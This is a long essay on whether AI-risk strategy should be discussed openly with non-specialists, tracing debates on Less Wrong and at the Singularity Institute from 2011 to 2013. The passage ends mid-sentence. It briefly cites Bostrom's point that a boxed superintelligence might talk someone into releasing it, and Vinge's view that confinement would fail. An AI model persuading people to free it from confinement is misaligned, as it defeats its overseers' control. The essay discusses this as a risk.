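# Should AI risk strategy be discussed openly with people who know little about it?

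## What is held back, from whom, and why

AI risk is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. The people who work on it have disagreed since at least 2011 about how much of their thinking to share with readers who have not studied it. An early exchange was in *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute*, a question thread on the forum Less Wrong.

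The disagreement is about discussing strategy, meaning what to do about the risk, who should do it and when. Strategic questions include whether anyone should try to slow AI development, whether a group that cares about safety should build advanced AI itself before less careful people do, and whether somebody should tell governments, and if so, what. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) put 25 questions of roughly this kind to the readers of Less Wrong. One is how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race. Another is how much a team building "Friendly AI" (AI that is safe and good for people) would have to spend on security. Question 3 is which problems are safe to discuss at all, with government intervention given as an example of one that might not be.

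Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, explaining why they founded the research organisation Convergence, define strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". They place it between research on values (what to aim for) and research on tactics (how to carry out a plan already chosen). By their definitions, deciding to reduce competition over human-level AI is strategy, and working out how the American and Chinese governments could come to trust each other about it is tactics. They admit that the boundary is gradual. People arguing about openness seldom make the distinction.

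A more important distinction is between strategy and technical work, which concerns how to build AI systems or make them safe. The reason to keep a technical result secret is much the same as for a weapon design: a competent reader could follow it as instructions. An argument about whether governments should regulate AI contains no instructions, so anyone who wants to keep it from strangers needs a different reason.

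### The forum, the institute and four audiences

Much of the early argument took place on Less Wrong, a public forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. *History of Less Wrong*, by Deku-shrub, Worley and colleagues, describes the forum's purpose as "refining the art of human rationality" and says activity peaked between 2011 and 2013, when the first disputes over strategy arose. Yudkowsky had also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Muehlhauser, as its chief executive, told Reddit users that it was the largest organisation devoted to making smarter-than-human AI safe and beneficial, and "basically a math research institute plus an advocacy group". It was still small. In an interview with Muehlhauser soon after hiring him as a researcher, MIRI (2011) mentioned that it had just raised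 $250,000 in a summer funding drive.

A research institute can confine itself to people who know the field, but an advocacy group has to talk to others, and the others differ a good deal. Four audiences recur in the dispute:

- specialists, who work on AI risk themselves and have at least met its main premises;
- interested forum readers, who have read some of the literature in their spare time and know it unevenly;
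- machine-learning researchers (who build AI systems that learn from data) and policymakers, who have expertise and power of their own but may never have met the argument that AI could be catastrophic;
- the general public.

Researchers and policymakers could both change the course of AI development directly, so a bad first impression on either group can do serious harm. Rozendal and colleagues warn that approaching the wrong policymakers, or approaching the right ones clumsily, could make governments less likely to take AI risk seriously, and that this damage could be hard to reverse. They also concede that it is hard to learn how receptive policymakers are without talking to them.

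Writing meant for one of these audiences can reach the others. People post on Less Wrong for interested forum readers, but journalists and ministry officials can read the same posts.

The audiences differ mostly in background knowledge, meaning what a reader must already know to follow a strategic argument and judge it fairly. This gap is usually called inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener believes and what the speaker claims. The term goes back to Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), whose main example is a biologist defending evolution. The biologist can tell a physicist that evolution is the simplest explanation, and the physicist will feel the force of that, knowing what simple explanations have achieved from Newton to Einstein. Someone who doesn't know that history hears a mildly interesting remark and wonders why the biologist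 makes so much of it. The listener then finds the biologist arrogant, and the biologist concludes that talking to non-scientists is pointless. In the version in Less Wrong's wiki entry *Inferential distance*, the biologist might first have to explain what counts as evidence, which is hard to do in a short conversation.

Yudkowsky traces the mistake to human prehistory, when people lived in small bands and everybody shared the same background knowledge. That explanation is conjecture, but the observation about biologists and physicists does not depend on it. He advises speakers to begin from what the audience already accepts and to go back further than seems necessary, since they tend to take one step back where they need two or more. He adds that telling listeners they lack the background does not help, because they will only feel condescended to. People on both sides of the dispute can appeal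 to the post, since it identifies a difficulty with talking to strangers but offers a longer explanation as the remedy.

Claims about AI risk tend to depend on many premises that non-specialists haven't encountered. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) remarks almost in passing that a superintelligent program confined to a text window might persuade someone to let it out. A specialist is already familiar with the ideas that such a program is possible, might have goals its makers did not intend, and could excel at persuasion. A legislator without that background may take the remark for science fiction.

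### Ways of holding back

Outright secrecy is only one way to hold information back. Most of the options below come from Nonlinear's notes on the literature about dangerous information. Nonlinear, which starts projects aimed at the long-term future, compiled the notes for its own use and then published them.

- Leave the thought unwritten, or stop pursuing it.
- Write it down and wait before deciding whether to publish.
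- Show it to a few chosen people.
- Publish part of it.
- Publish it in wording that makes misuse less likely.
- Say something milder than one believes.

The last of these, softening an opinion, differs from the others because it may give people a false belief about what the speaker thinks, whereas withholding a private memo leaves them knowing less than they might. Choosing one's wording can gradually turn into softening one's opinion. Showing a text to only a few people requires somebody to decide who gets access, a difficulty that Corey Wood, who compiled the notes for Nonlinear, raises in a comment.

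### Reasons for holding back

The worry closest to inferential distance is that readers will misjudge the speaker. Yudkowsky holds that an audience which hears a claim without visible support "just thinks you're crazy". Bostrom describes a related danger he calls signaling hazard, in which harm comes from what a statement leads people to believe about the person making it. Serious academics may avoid topics that attract crackpots for fear of looking like crackpots themselves. Individuals can suffer undeserved damage to their reputations, and society can lose if the ablest researchers avoid an important subject or approach it only through heavy formalism that cranks would find hard to imitate. In 2011, a small institute whose new researcher called himself an autodidact presumably had little academic standing to protect it from being misjudged.

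People who do take the speaker seriously may still pass on a distorted version. Fidelity is how much of an idea's detail and qualification survives retelling, and strategic arguments are full of qualifications. A proposal to delay one kind of AI research until certain safety problems are solved can easily be retold as a wish to ban computers. Nonlinear's notes use the phrase "memetic downside risks" for the harm that ideas do as they change in retelling. They also list "idea inoculation", in which presenting an idea leads people to dismiss the risk. People who first hear a poor version of the idea may then dismiss a better one.

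A graver fear is that readers will understand what they learn and use it to do harm. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His plainest example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Because the definition covers only true information, it excludes the harm that garbled versions do. Strategic discussion rarely contains anything like a genetic sequence. Attention hazards are more often relevant to it, because drawing attention to a potent idea can increase risk even when the idea is already known. For example, if experts on national defence constantly talk about the threat of viral weapons, an adversary with a hundred possible means of attack learns which one his targets fear most.

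The parallel for AI would be a government that hears a warning about dangerously powerful systems and remembers mainly that they are powerful. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* recommends introducing policymakers to AI through safety before they come to see it as a source of military advantage, because first impressions tend to stick. The essay offers this as a reason to speak early, but the same premise would worry anyone who doubts that policymakers will remember the part about safety.

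Nonlinear's notes suggest two tests for whether to withhold an idea. Potency is the size of the possible effect, meaning how many people it would touch, how severely and for how long. Counterfactual rarity depends on how many others already know the information or soon will. The notes suggest controlling the information if an idea is potent and rare, and controlling what people do with it if it is potent but common. "Perhaps governments should intervene in AI" seems potent but not at all rare, which is a reason not to keep it secret. But the notes also warn against assuming that others know what you know. People could have poisoned Tylenol capsules long before anyone did, and once one case was publicized, others followed at once. Disclosure is also hard to undo. When several people hold the same idea, the one who most overestimates the benefit of publishing it can decide for all of them,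 a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

The remaining reason for holding material back is effort rather than danger. It takes time to explain an argument to people who know little about the field and to answer them, and much of what they say may repeat points that specialists settled long ago. If ten informed colleagues will criticise a draft in private, an eleventh comment from a stranger may not be worth the work of making the draft intelligible to outsiders. This reasoning depends on an estimate of what outsiders would contribute, and an author who never asks them has little to base it on.

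Not all of these reasons support making less information public. Bostrom notes that when partial information is dangerous, the best response may be to supply more of it, and that some other hazards are best handled by choosing the format and setting carefully. Supplying more information suits misjudgement and distortion fairly well, since a fuller account could correct both, but it would not stop a reader who would use that account to do harm.

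### What openness is good for

The most direct benefit that defenders of openness can claim is that it helps correct errors. Nonlinear summarises an essay on secrecy which argues that closed projects lose the outside experts who would have pointed out their flaws, and that internal disputes then tend to be won by whoever pleases the right people. Wood objects that private companies keep their product development secret without failing in this way. Florian Dorner, who also commented on the notes, replies that companies have strong profit incentives, whereas success in government is much harder to measure. An institute working to prevent a future catastrophe is more like government in this respect, because it can't learn from sales figures that its strategy is wrong.

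Openness also helps with recruitment. Talented people do not enter a field that looks empty or short of money, and a field tends to look empty when its best thinking is kept private. People also coordinate less well when each sees only part of the plan. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* argues that once a policy idea is public, people its originator has never met can start working on it. Some strategies could hardly proceed in private. A general slowdown of AI development would need the agreement of companies and governments, which cannot agree to a proposal they have not heard.

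Secrecy can also weaken accountability. Bostrom observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on how insiders in a culture of secrecy come to depend on their access for status and power. Outsiders therefore have some reason to doubt an insider who says a subject is too dangerous for them. Bostrom also describes a less obvious harm, which he calls norm hazard. Norms of truth-seeking and truthful reporting are fragile, and convenient exceptions may weaken them. He thinks this may be the strongest argument for an uncompromising policy of openness, though he does not commit to that policy.

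Nonlinear's notes include one attempt to put both sides into a single sum. If the probability of human extinction is all that counts, the value of a public statement is

V = ΔI − ΔIH

where ΔI is the increase in the chance of survival that comes from being better prepared, and ΔIH is the increase in risk that comes from what bad actors learn. The formula is clear about harmful use and silent about most of the rest. Damage to a speaker's reputation, a garbled retelling and a wasted afternoon would all need terms of their own, and nobody has measured even the two terms that it has.

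The limited evidence is mixed. Bostrom cites a study by Meade and Stasavage (2008) of the committee that sets American interest rates. After the Federal Reserve began to publish detailed transcripts of the meetings, members seem to have voiced less dissent, and the quality of debate appears to have fallen. Publicity discouraged the disagreement needed to correct errors. But suppression can also backfire. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Nonlinear questions in its notes how common such failures are, because discussions of them keep returning to about ten examples and successful suppression would go uncounted.

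## The 2011 exchange at the Singularity Institute

In November 2011 the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) made Luke Muehlhauser, who had been a researcher there for two months, its executive director. The same day he invited members of Less Wrong to question him about the organisation. Under his post, *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute*, Wei Dai argued with Muehlhauser and two other institute staff, Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon, about whether the institute should explain its strategy in public. Dai was a forum member who had published work on cryptography and proposed a decision theory.

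Muehlhauser said at the outset that he cared about transparency, and he had just spent more than 100 hours on the institute's first strategic plan, and his colleagues had spent dozens more. But the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) is mostly a list of things to do, such as looking for researchers at mathematics contests and estimating "current AI risk levels". It gives a sentence or two of reasoning for each of its main priorities, and Dai wanted the rest of the reasoning.

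### What Dai was asking for

Dai was curious because the institute hoped one day to build Friendly AI itself, and he was afraid that with enough money it would go ahead without properly weighing the costs. A talented team could still make a philosophical or programming error and produce an unfriendly AI, leak advances to others, or set off an arms race. Shulman replied that the staff did try to estimate these risks, and that he would want a team that could abandon any line of research it couldn't show to be safe.

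Dai then drew an analogy with cryptography, where even after decades of practice, people still discover that a proof of a system's security was wrong or used the wrong definition of security. He expected proofs that an AI is friendly to be more fragile. Shulman agreed.

So a public discussion of strategy with an outsider had already gone fairly well before anyone in the thread argued about whether to have one. Dai was an unusual outsider, and the review article he recommended cited his own attack on a widely used security protocol. But the institute could not have known in advance which readers would be like him.

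The discussion then turned to the minutes of board meetings. Shulman liked the idea of recording meetings but worried that "signalling issues with a diverse external audience can hinder accurate discussion of important topics". Staff would find it harder to be frank about the weaknesses of a possible speaker or employee. One commenter predicted that people would make the real decisions in informal talks beforehand, making the minutes "a work of fiction". Muehlhauser opposed publication too. He said the institute would have to spend a lot of time explaining each decision or face criticism for decisions that looked arbitrary.

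Dai did not insist on minutes. He asked the institute to find some other way to explain its reasoning, and gave four benefits:

- other people might follow the example and think strategically about their own choices;
- outsiders could review the reasoning and point out mistakes;
- donors could see that good reasons lay behind the decisions;
- everyone working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) could exchange ideas more easily.

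### Expert hours against writing hours

Muehlhauser agreed that he should explain more and said he was working on it, but the arguments were "strewn across dozens of conversations", mostly outside board meetings, and somebody would have to gather them. He also expected his strategic thinking to gain more from an hour with Paul Christiano and an hour with Nick Bostrom than from four hours writing up a subject "so that passersby can comment on it". Both men already knew the field, and he thought it took a great deal of effort to become informed enough to give useful strategic advice.

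The comparison is easier to examine as an inequality. Publishing is the better use of the time if

C + R − L > E

where C is the value of the comments, R the value of any recruits, L the loss of reputation, and E the value of spending the same hours with experts. Nobody in the thread put numbers to any of these. The following ones are invented, and the unit is the value of one hour's talk with an expert.

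- Writing takes four hours that could have gone to talk, so E = 4.
- Two readers make useful comments, each worth half an hour of expert talk, so C = 1.
- The post has a 5% chance of bringing in a recruit whose work is worth 200, so R = 10.
- It has a 2% chance of driving away a donor worth 150, so L = 3.

The left side is 1 + 10 − 3 = 8, so Muehlhauser should publish. If the chance of a recruit is 2% instead, R falls to 4, the left side falls to 2, and he should talk to Bostrom. The two sides are equal at 3%. Comments hardly matter in this example, so Muehlhauser could have been right about passersby but wrong about publishing.

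His wording covered only "benefit to my strategic thinking". That includes the mistakes outsiders might catch and perhaps some of the exchange of ideas. It leaves out most of what Dai had listed, including donors, recruits and anything others working on the same risks might learn.

Muehlhauser also qualified his argument. On some subjects the institute had already finished its productive discussions with Christiano, Bostrom and others, and he thought writing up the results was worthwhile. His argument therefore supports talking to experts first and publishing afterwards. Expert conversation presumably yields less as it goes on, and neither Christiano nor Bostrom had unlimited time. The comparison doesn't justify keeping strategy private indefinitely, and Muehlhauser didn't claim that it did.

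Open discussion takes time, both to write and to read the replies. Below the video in which Muehlhauser answered the forum's questions, someone from the institute admitted to sometimes missing informative comments.

Dai thought Muehlhauser was overestimating the work. He suggested that Muehlhauser explain the ideas just as he would to Christiano and Bostrom, and let other readers answer questions from anyone who got lost. That would save writing time, but it would probably raise L. A newcomer reading a text written for Bostrom has to cross the whole inferential distance alone, at least until someone answers his question, and in the meantime he may decide that the author is a crank.

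### The decision-theory precedent

Dai had seen the institute cite a lack of time before. Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, and one of its best-known puzzles is Newcomb's problem. You may take a closed box, or both the closed box and a second box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and has otherwise left it empty. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking it alone, yet the people who take only the closed box end up rich. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky treats the person choosing as a computation whose result is correlated with other computations, such as the predictor's, and concludes that one should take only the closed box.

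For a while Yudkowsky had told Less Wrong that he had such a theory but hadn't explained it, because it "would require a long sequence to write up". Members tried to guess what it was. In 2009 Dai posted an alternative of his own, saying Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his soon. When Yudkowsky finally indicated what his theory was mainly about, Dai asked why he hadn't mentioned it earlier and saved people a lot of time. Yudkowsky replied that he had been saving the idea for a doctoral thesis or another publication, and had also been using the puzzle to test would-be AI researchers. Neither reason concerned danger or how strangers would react.

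He then posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a quick list of starting ideas from which a reader could rebuild the theory "given sufficient background knowledge". He still suspected that a proper explanation needed a small book. He later acknowledged that the list might not have made sense to a lay audience, but it was enough for Dai and some others.

In the 2011 thread Dai claimed two results for this openness, progress and people. The progress is fairly easy to confirm. Open Philanthropy (2011) published notes on the institute from early that year, in which Jasen Murray commented that its visiting fellows had been formalising and revising updateless decision theory, which grew out of Dai's posts. The August plan proposed to use Less Wrong "for collaborative problem-solving", and named the forum's earlier progress on decision theory as the model. The plan didn't mention strategy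 there, but Dai was asking for little more than an extension of what Muehlhauser had already written. Some years later Soares and Fallenstein still gave decision theory its own section in the institute's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

The claim about people is weaker. According to Dai, some participants in the discussions became research associates of the institute. But he had also pointed out elsewhere in the thread that years of Yudkowsky's public writing had apparently not brought the institute "even a single full-time FAI researcher" (FAI is Friendly AI). Both statements can be true, because the institute distinguished associates from the researchers it hired. Shulman blamed the institute's lack of a core team and research programme for new people to join. If he was right, openness had attracted interest that the institute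 couldn't use. Nobody gave a count of how many people came because of the decision-theory posts.

Muehlhauser doubted that strategy would appeal to people as much as decision theory had. He thought people liked decision theory because they could see results that most of the field could agree on. With strategy, they might never find out whether another plan would have gone better, or at least not with confidence for another five years.

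Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, replied that the decision-theory results were "so tenuous" that they mainly clarified what remained to be done. Later disagreement supports his view. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz examines the successor to Yudkowsky's theory and rejects its answer to a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. He argues that taking both boxes is rational and taking one is irrational. If the forum remained enthusiastic despite that much disagreement, its enthusiasm can't have depended on settled results.

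Salamon replied from her experience at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, where people sometimes sat around a whiteboard with odd strategic ideas and felt they were making progress when one sounded more promising than usual. She suspected that doing the same on Less Wrong would attract people who could think about strategy, though they would be less mathematically inclined and there would be "more surrounding political chaos". Muehlhauser said this changed his attitude a bit. It shouldn't have changed it much, because an idea can sound promising at a whiteboard for years, and his point about slow feedback still holds. But if results come too late to correct a bad strategy, the institute has more need of critics who might catch the mistake in time.

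The political chaos seems a better reason for doubting the precedent. Very few people will stop giving money to an institute because of its answer to Newcomb's problem, but many more might because of its view of who should build the first powerful AI. Dai's case in 2011 also left out a risk of working on decision theory. He wrote on the forum in 2012 that he had mostly stopped this work because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI.

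### The fear of sounding crazy

Muehlhauser granted that publishing would bring some useful feedback, but he worried that readers without enough background would penalise him "for sounding crazy". He compared it to explaining artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) to someone who assumes the mind isn't physical. That person would find both a thinking machine and any plan for dealing with one absurd.

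To illustrate the penalty, he quoted Scott Adams, who drew the comic strip *Dilbert*. Adams had hoped that his blog would bring new readers to the strip. Instead he found that a reader who liked nine posts but objected to a tenth would announce that he could never read *Dilbert* again. Adams said that every post reduced his income, even if 90% of readers loved it, and that most of the bad reactions came from misunderstanding, because many readers couldn't tell when he was joking.

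If Adams was right, an author can lose most readers even when each post is widely liked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each reader dislikes one post in ten at random and leaves permanently the first time. After ten posts, about 65% of the original readers (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would have left, even though nine in ten of those still reading liked each post. A cautious author would then write less, or avoid writing anything that anybody could dislike.

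The evidence for this is one cartoonist's impression of his own earnings, and his situation is a doubtful match for the institute's. People who read a comic strip have no particular reason to want the artist's opinions and can easily stop reading, whereas people who read a post about AI strategy presumably want to read about strategy. But in one respect the comparison suits the institute better than Muehlhauser said. In its plan, the institute calls the community around Less Wrong "a critical source of funding and talent", and an organisation that depends on one community could be hurt if even a few people left.

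Ridicule was a real possibility. GiveWell (2010), which evaluates charities, had written that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off. In the same post, it still declined to recommend the institute to donors. In the thread, a user called quartz asked how the institute would deal with its "perceived and actual lack of rigor". The question received 86 net votes, making it the second most popular. Muehlhauser suspected that many people's real objection was the lack of peer-reviewed papers. One reply to quartz reported that the philosopher David Chalmers considered the decision-theory work a major advance and was frustrated that the institute hadn't done more to bring it to academic philosophers.

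These complaints are more about research than strategy, so they don't refute Muehlhauser. But they show that the institute could lose respect by publishing too little, a risk his comparison with Adams leaves out. L in the inequality should be the reputation lost by speaking minus the reputation lost by keeping quiet, and it could be negative.

He asked Dai and Salamon whether it was reasonable to worry about discussing strategy in detail with Less Wrong readers, most of whom had "far less understanding of the relevant issues". Dai asked for an example of something he might say that would sound crazy. Nesov was also curious and suggested continuing the discussion in private. No example appeared in the thread. This makes the fear hard to judge, because readers would presumably react quite differently to a proposal to lobby governments than to a proposal that a small group should take control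 of AI.

A user called XiXiDu replied to Dai, in effect, that the institute's people already sounded crazy. XiXiDu wrote that they believed heaven and hell were possible and that merely thinking about certain conjectures in decision theory might be dangerous. Forum users voted the comment well below zero. If XiXiDu was right, the comment supports Dai's position, because an institute already seen as strange has less to lose by explaining itself.

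### Salamon's admission and what it revealed

Salamon's answer to Muehlhauser received nine net votes, while his two comments about the penalty received one each. She agreed that a detailed exploration of strategy would alienate some readers. She guessed that this was not reason enough to avoid it, but said that she could easily be wrong and that many people disagreed. She also said that she had used two of the earlier arguments herself, that explaining would take too long and that people would have no sense of progress, as "excuses/rationalizations". She had actually wanted to avoid alienating people and starting conflicts whose outcomes she couldn't predict.

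She was speaking for herself, so it doesn't follow that Muehlhauser was rationalising too. His time was limited whatever her motives. Still, as Dai answered his objections, they shifted from time to reputation and then to the lack of visible results, as one would expect if some further worry lay behind them. The wish to avoid conflict was also new to the discussion. More background reading doesn't resolve that concern, because two well-informed people can still quarrel over who should control a powerful technology.

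XiXiDu, who had asked the most popular question in the thread, replied that Salamon's sentence about alienating people was worse for public relations than any particular detail could be, because it forced readers to imagine what horrible strategies the institute might be considering. XiXiDu would not give money to an organisation that admitted to such strategies or kept them secret. XiXiDu argued that since the institute demanded proof that an AI was safe before its release, and would not accept that it merely seemed friendly, the institute should prove its own good intentions or open all its work.

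Salamon evidently had some difficulty choosing her words. Her comment refers to people "in the SingInst fan base", but the replies quote a different version, "some SingInst-ers", which a reader could easily take to mean the staff. One reader, wedrifid, seems to have done so, and asked what the human resources department had been doing.

Another commenter answered XiXiDu with a point about probability. Almost any definite strategy for AI would alienate somebody, so Salamon's remark was about as likely from an institute with a decent plan as from one with a terrible plan. Write T for "the institute has a terrible secret strategy" and A for "Salamon says that discussing strategy would alienate some people". By Bayes' rule,

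odds of T after A = odds of T before A × P(A | T) / P(A | not T)

If the fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is about one, the reader learns almost nothing about T from the admission. The ratio might be near one because even a decent plan is likely to put someone off when many people read it. For example, if each of 500 readers has only a 1% chance of being put off (both figures are invented), the chance that at least one is put off is over 99%.

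That answer is largely right, but it understates Salamon's comment. Besides saying that somebody would object, she said that the alienation might be reason enough to avoid the discussion, and that many people thought it was. Such caution is somewhat more likely if the plans are bad, but people hiding something terrible also have a motive not to mention it on a public forum, which makes the comment weaker evidence of bad plans. Suppose the comment is twice as likely if the plans are bad as if they aren't, and a reader began with a 2% suspicion that they are. The odds go from 1:49 to 2:49, and the suspicion rises to just under 4%.

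XiXiDu objected that when the stakes are this high, people should act on the worse possibility even if the evidence is neutral. That may be right, but then the distrust was justified before Salamon wrote anything, so her honesty doesn't justify it. The other commenter had already pointed out that XiXiDu could have written the same attack if Salamon had never posted.

A calmer version of the worry had come up elsewhere in the thread. The user orthonormal asked what the institute was doing to make itself "transparently trustworthy", beyond saying that selfishness would be silly when the stakes were so large. Muehlhauser replied that he hadn't spent much time on this because he doubted that anyone who had met the staff suspected them. Orthonormal asked whether he would accept the same assurance from a large government or corporation working on advanced AI. Nesov answered that the institute was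 still far from building anything, so for now people should be concerned with its competence and could leave the question of its motives for later. That is reasonable for 2011, but it gives readers no way to tell when the institute's motives should start to concern them.

The probability argument does not settle the original complaint, which was about public relations and so depends on what readers will infer. Some will infer things that Bayes' rule doesn't support, as XiXiDu plainly did. The other commenter reported no alarm at Salamon's comment and some at XiXiDu's. The votes, plus nine for Salamon and minus five for the attack, suggest that most voters were not alarmed by Salamon's comment either. But they were forum regulars, so their reaction is poor evidence of how a journalist or a new donor would have read the same sentence.

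The institute could have checked several of these claims against its own records. Its plan called for an up-to-date donor database and work logs that the board could read, which together might have shown how long a strategic post took to write and whether any donors stopped giving after it appeared. Nobody in the thread cited such records or proposed testing the response with one post on a contentious question. Even with good data, how much reputation to risk for better criticism would still have been partly a matter of judgement. Muehlhauser began an open series on strategy within a few months, before anyone had established whether readers would punish him for it.

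## An open strategy series and a quick post, 2012 to 2013

In early 2012 Muehlhauser began explaining strategy in public, as Dai had asked, with a Less Wrong series titled *AI Risk & Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis*. A few months earlier he had doubted that writing for casual readers was a good use of his time, but in the introduction he said the main reason for discussing strategy was to "draw on a wide spectrum of human expertise and processing power". He wanted help judging the value of projects such as forming a Friendly AI team or finding ways to confine an AI. He wrote that experiments could not settle such questions, because nobody can try several intelligence explosions (in which an AI rapidly improves itself) and see which works best.

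He also tried to raise his readers' background knowledge. In the introduction he recommended a list of core readings to finish before taking part, and the next two instalments give more background. One is a history of concern about AI, meant to "bring everyone up to speed", in which he said he would not tackle any strategy questions directly. The other, dated 31 March 2012, is a timeline of early arguments. It runs from Samuel Butler, who in 1863 wanted every machine destroyed, to Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that physical confinement would not hold a superintelligence.

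Dai told Muehlhauser that the timeline probably hadn't been worth his time, since knowing who first had an idea doesn't help much in deciding what to do now. Muehlhauser replied that his assistants had done most of the work. He thought the history could reduce hero worship by showing how many people had contributed. He had also seen a remote chance of finding a good idea that was new to him, but he hadn't found one.

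The timeline post does describe an earlier case of private discussion. The extropians mailing list, launched in 1991, hosted hundreds of discussions in which people proposed ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so publishing them would require permission from everyone involved, which Muehlhauser considered nearly impossible to get. He posted what he could find from 1998 onward. Dai noticed that search engines couldn't index the source of those files, so he posted a searchable copy. He then found that it included messages from 1996 and 1997, and asked why Muehlhauser had called those private. Muehlhauser said he had probably got the year wrong.

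### Why the series stopped

At least four parts of the series appeared in the spring of 2012, including Muehlhauser's 1 April list of questions for readers. One question was whether there is such a thing as bad publicity for work on AI risk. These four parts prepared readers for a strategic analysis but did not include one.

Later that year Dai asked why the institute and the forum had produced no good strategists. Muehlhauser replied that the series had stalled because he had other priorities and because continuing it would now take a lot of work without clear write-ups of the standard material. Salamon and Shulman, who knew that material well, were both unavailable at the time. Much of what Muehlhauser wanted his audience to know existed as "scribbled notes and half-finished models", so a reading list could not fully close the gap in background knowledge.

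He expected help from a wiki on AI risk and from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he thought would come out in mid or late 2013. In a May 2013 comment under the timeline, he was 75% confident that the book would be published between October 2013 and April 2014. By September he had moved his interval to between March 2014 and June 2015, mostly because of the publisher. Anyone waiting for the basics to appear in print before discussing strategy would have waited at least two years from the start of the series.

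In the same exchange he said that before anyone could tell whether a person would be useful as a strategist, that person would have to read 500 pages and spend months talking regularly with the institute or with Bostrom's centre in Oxford. When the institute said it needed strategists, he heard from people who had thought about the subject for a month and read fewer than 100 pages. Staff then wasted time trying to steer them towards something more valuable. Someone suggested in reply that these people be sent to Less Wrong to prove themselves, which would at least have moved the work of sorting them from the staff to the forum.

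### Open early, closed late

In the comments on the series, Vladimir Nesov proposed a compromise: people should work openly on the theory of Friendly AI at first, then stop encouraging open work at some later point. He thought an open project would develop the theory faster, and that a project closed from the beginning would probably never get started. But openness looked to him like "a clearly bad idea towards the endgame", when somebody might be close to building a Friendly AI. He believed that point had not come, because the theory was then "nil". Early openness, he thought, would help the later closed project by showing when the theory was clear enough to act on, and would give talented young mathematicians a reason to join.

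Nesov was talking about technical work, such as decision theory, and his argument applies only partly to strategy. A plan to influence a government might also work better if its opponents learned of it late, but a plan that needs wide agreement has to stay public to the end.

Dai objected that the proposal assumed there would be an endgame. He thought people might well decide never to build Friendly AI with unenhanced human minds, and instead wait for intelligence amplification (technology that makes people smarter) or whole brain emulation (running a copy of someone's brain on a computer). In that case no closed project would use the open theory, while people building unfriendly AI could use it straight away. Open research would then leave less time for the alternatives.

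Nesov granted that the research might raise the risk within any given number of years. He cared more about the risk of never solving the problem, which he put, from memory, at about 95% with early research and 97% without it. On those guesses, early research raises the chance of eventual success from 3% to 5%. That benefit would disappear if he had underestimated the harm to Dai's alternatives by two percentage points, and neither man could estimate anything that precisely. Another commenter thought such distant effects were too unpredictable to weigh against near-term losses, and wanted the research to stop until Dai and others with reservations agreed to it. Muehlhauser said the strategy series would return to the question, but he apparently never devoted a part to it.

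The proposal also has no way to stop the work. In 2013 Dai asked Muehlhauser what would happen if the institute, by then called MIRI, attracted many people to technical problems and later decided that the work was dangerous: "how do you get everyone to stop?" Researchers drawn in by the mathematics might keep going for its own sake, and MIRI would have no authority over them.

### Dai's case for a community of strategists

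That question came up under Dai's post *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, where he and Muehlhauser had a long exchange around September 2013. Dai worried that a team set up to judge whether Friendly AI was feasible would become too attached to the project to say no. Commenters suggested separate teams to attack each other's designs, as cryptographers do. Dai pointed out that every such safeguard would multiply the cost and slow the team down, while people who didn't care about safety could continue at full speed.

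He concluded that more people should be working on strategy, and he couldn't see why MIRI was making "almost no efforts" to interest them in it. He suggested more posts on Less Wrong and workshops on strategic problems. MIRI had moved away from strategy research. In *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser explains that at the start of the year he had switched from favouring strategy research to favouring technical research. He thought nobody else would make the technical progress, and he expected some strategic insights to come only from working on Friendly AI.

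Muehlhauser disputed the description "almost no efforts". He had started the 2012 series, published strategic analyses on MIRI's blog and interviewed experts, and MIRI paid Shulman, who worked mostly on strategy. Dai asked why the analyses weren't on Less Wrong. One that Muehlhauser had cross-posted there drew 11 comments, while the blog version drew none. Muehlhauser replied that he was partly trying to get a discussion going on the blog. So some of MIRI's strategic work was public, but hardly anybody discussed it where it was published.

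Much of the rest existed only in a few people's heads. Muehlhauser said that MIRI's strategy meetings quickly reached arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for more than five years but that he had never seen written down. He said this was because there was so much to write, people had other projects, and they were reluctant to publish half-baked reasoning under their own names. He had hired people to interview the two men and write up notes, but this mostly hadn't worked unless he did it himself. He also wasn't sure that writing about strategy was the best use of Yudkowsky's time. New donors and workshop participants most often said they had found MIRI through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction.

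Dai called the situation "crazy". He said that if Yudkowsky and Shulman couldn't write their ideas down, others would have to redo the work, and that MIRI was wrongly discouraging them by saying they must first catch up with unpublished knowledge. He added that such knowledge wasn't even very good for guiding MIRI, since outsiders couldn't check it. Muehlhauser believed Dai could reinvent much of it but doubted that almost anyone else could.

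A third commenter replied that even if outsiders got only 5% of the way to what the insiders knew, writing it up could still be a net benefit if many more people then examined it. But the commenter added that Yudkowsky and others might not reply to such posts, and then readers couldn't tell a new idea from one with an obvious rebuttal that its author had missed.

Repeated work can be informative in itself. Elsewhere under Dai's post, a commenter described how publishers give one text to two proofreaders and estimate the remaining errors from how far their corrections overlap. A standard estimate of the number both missed is

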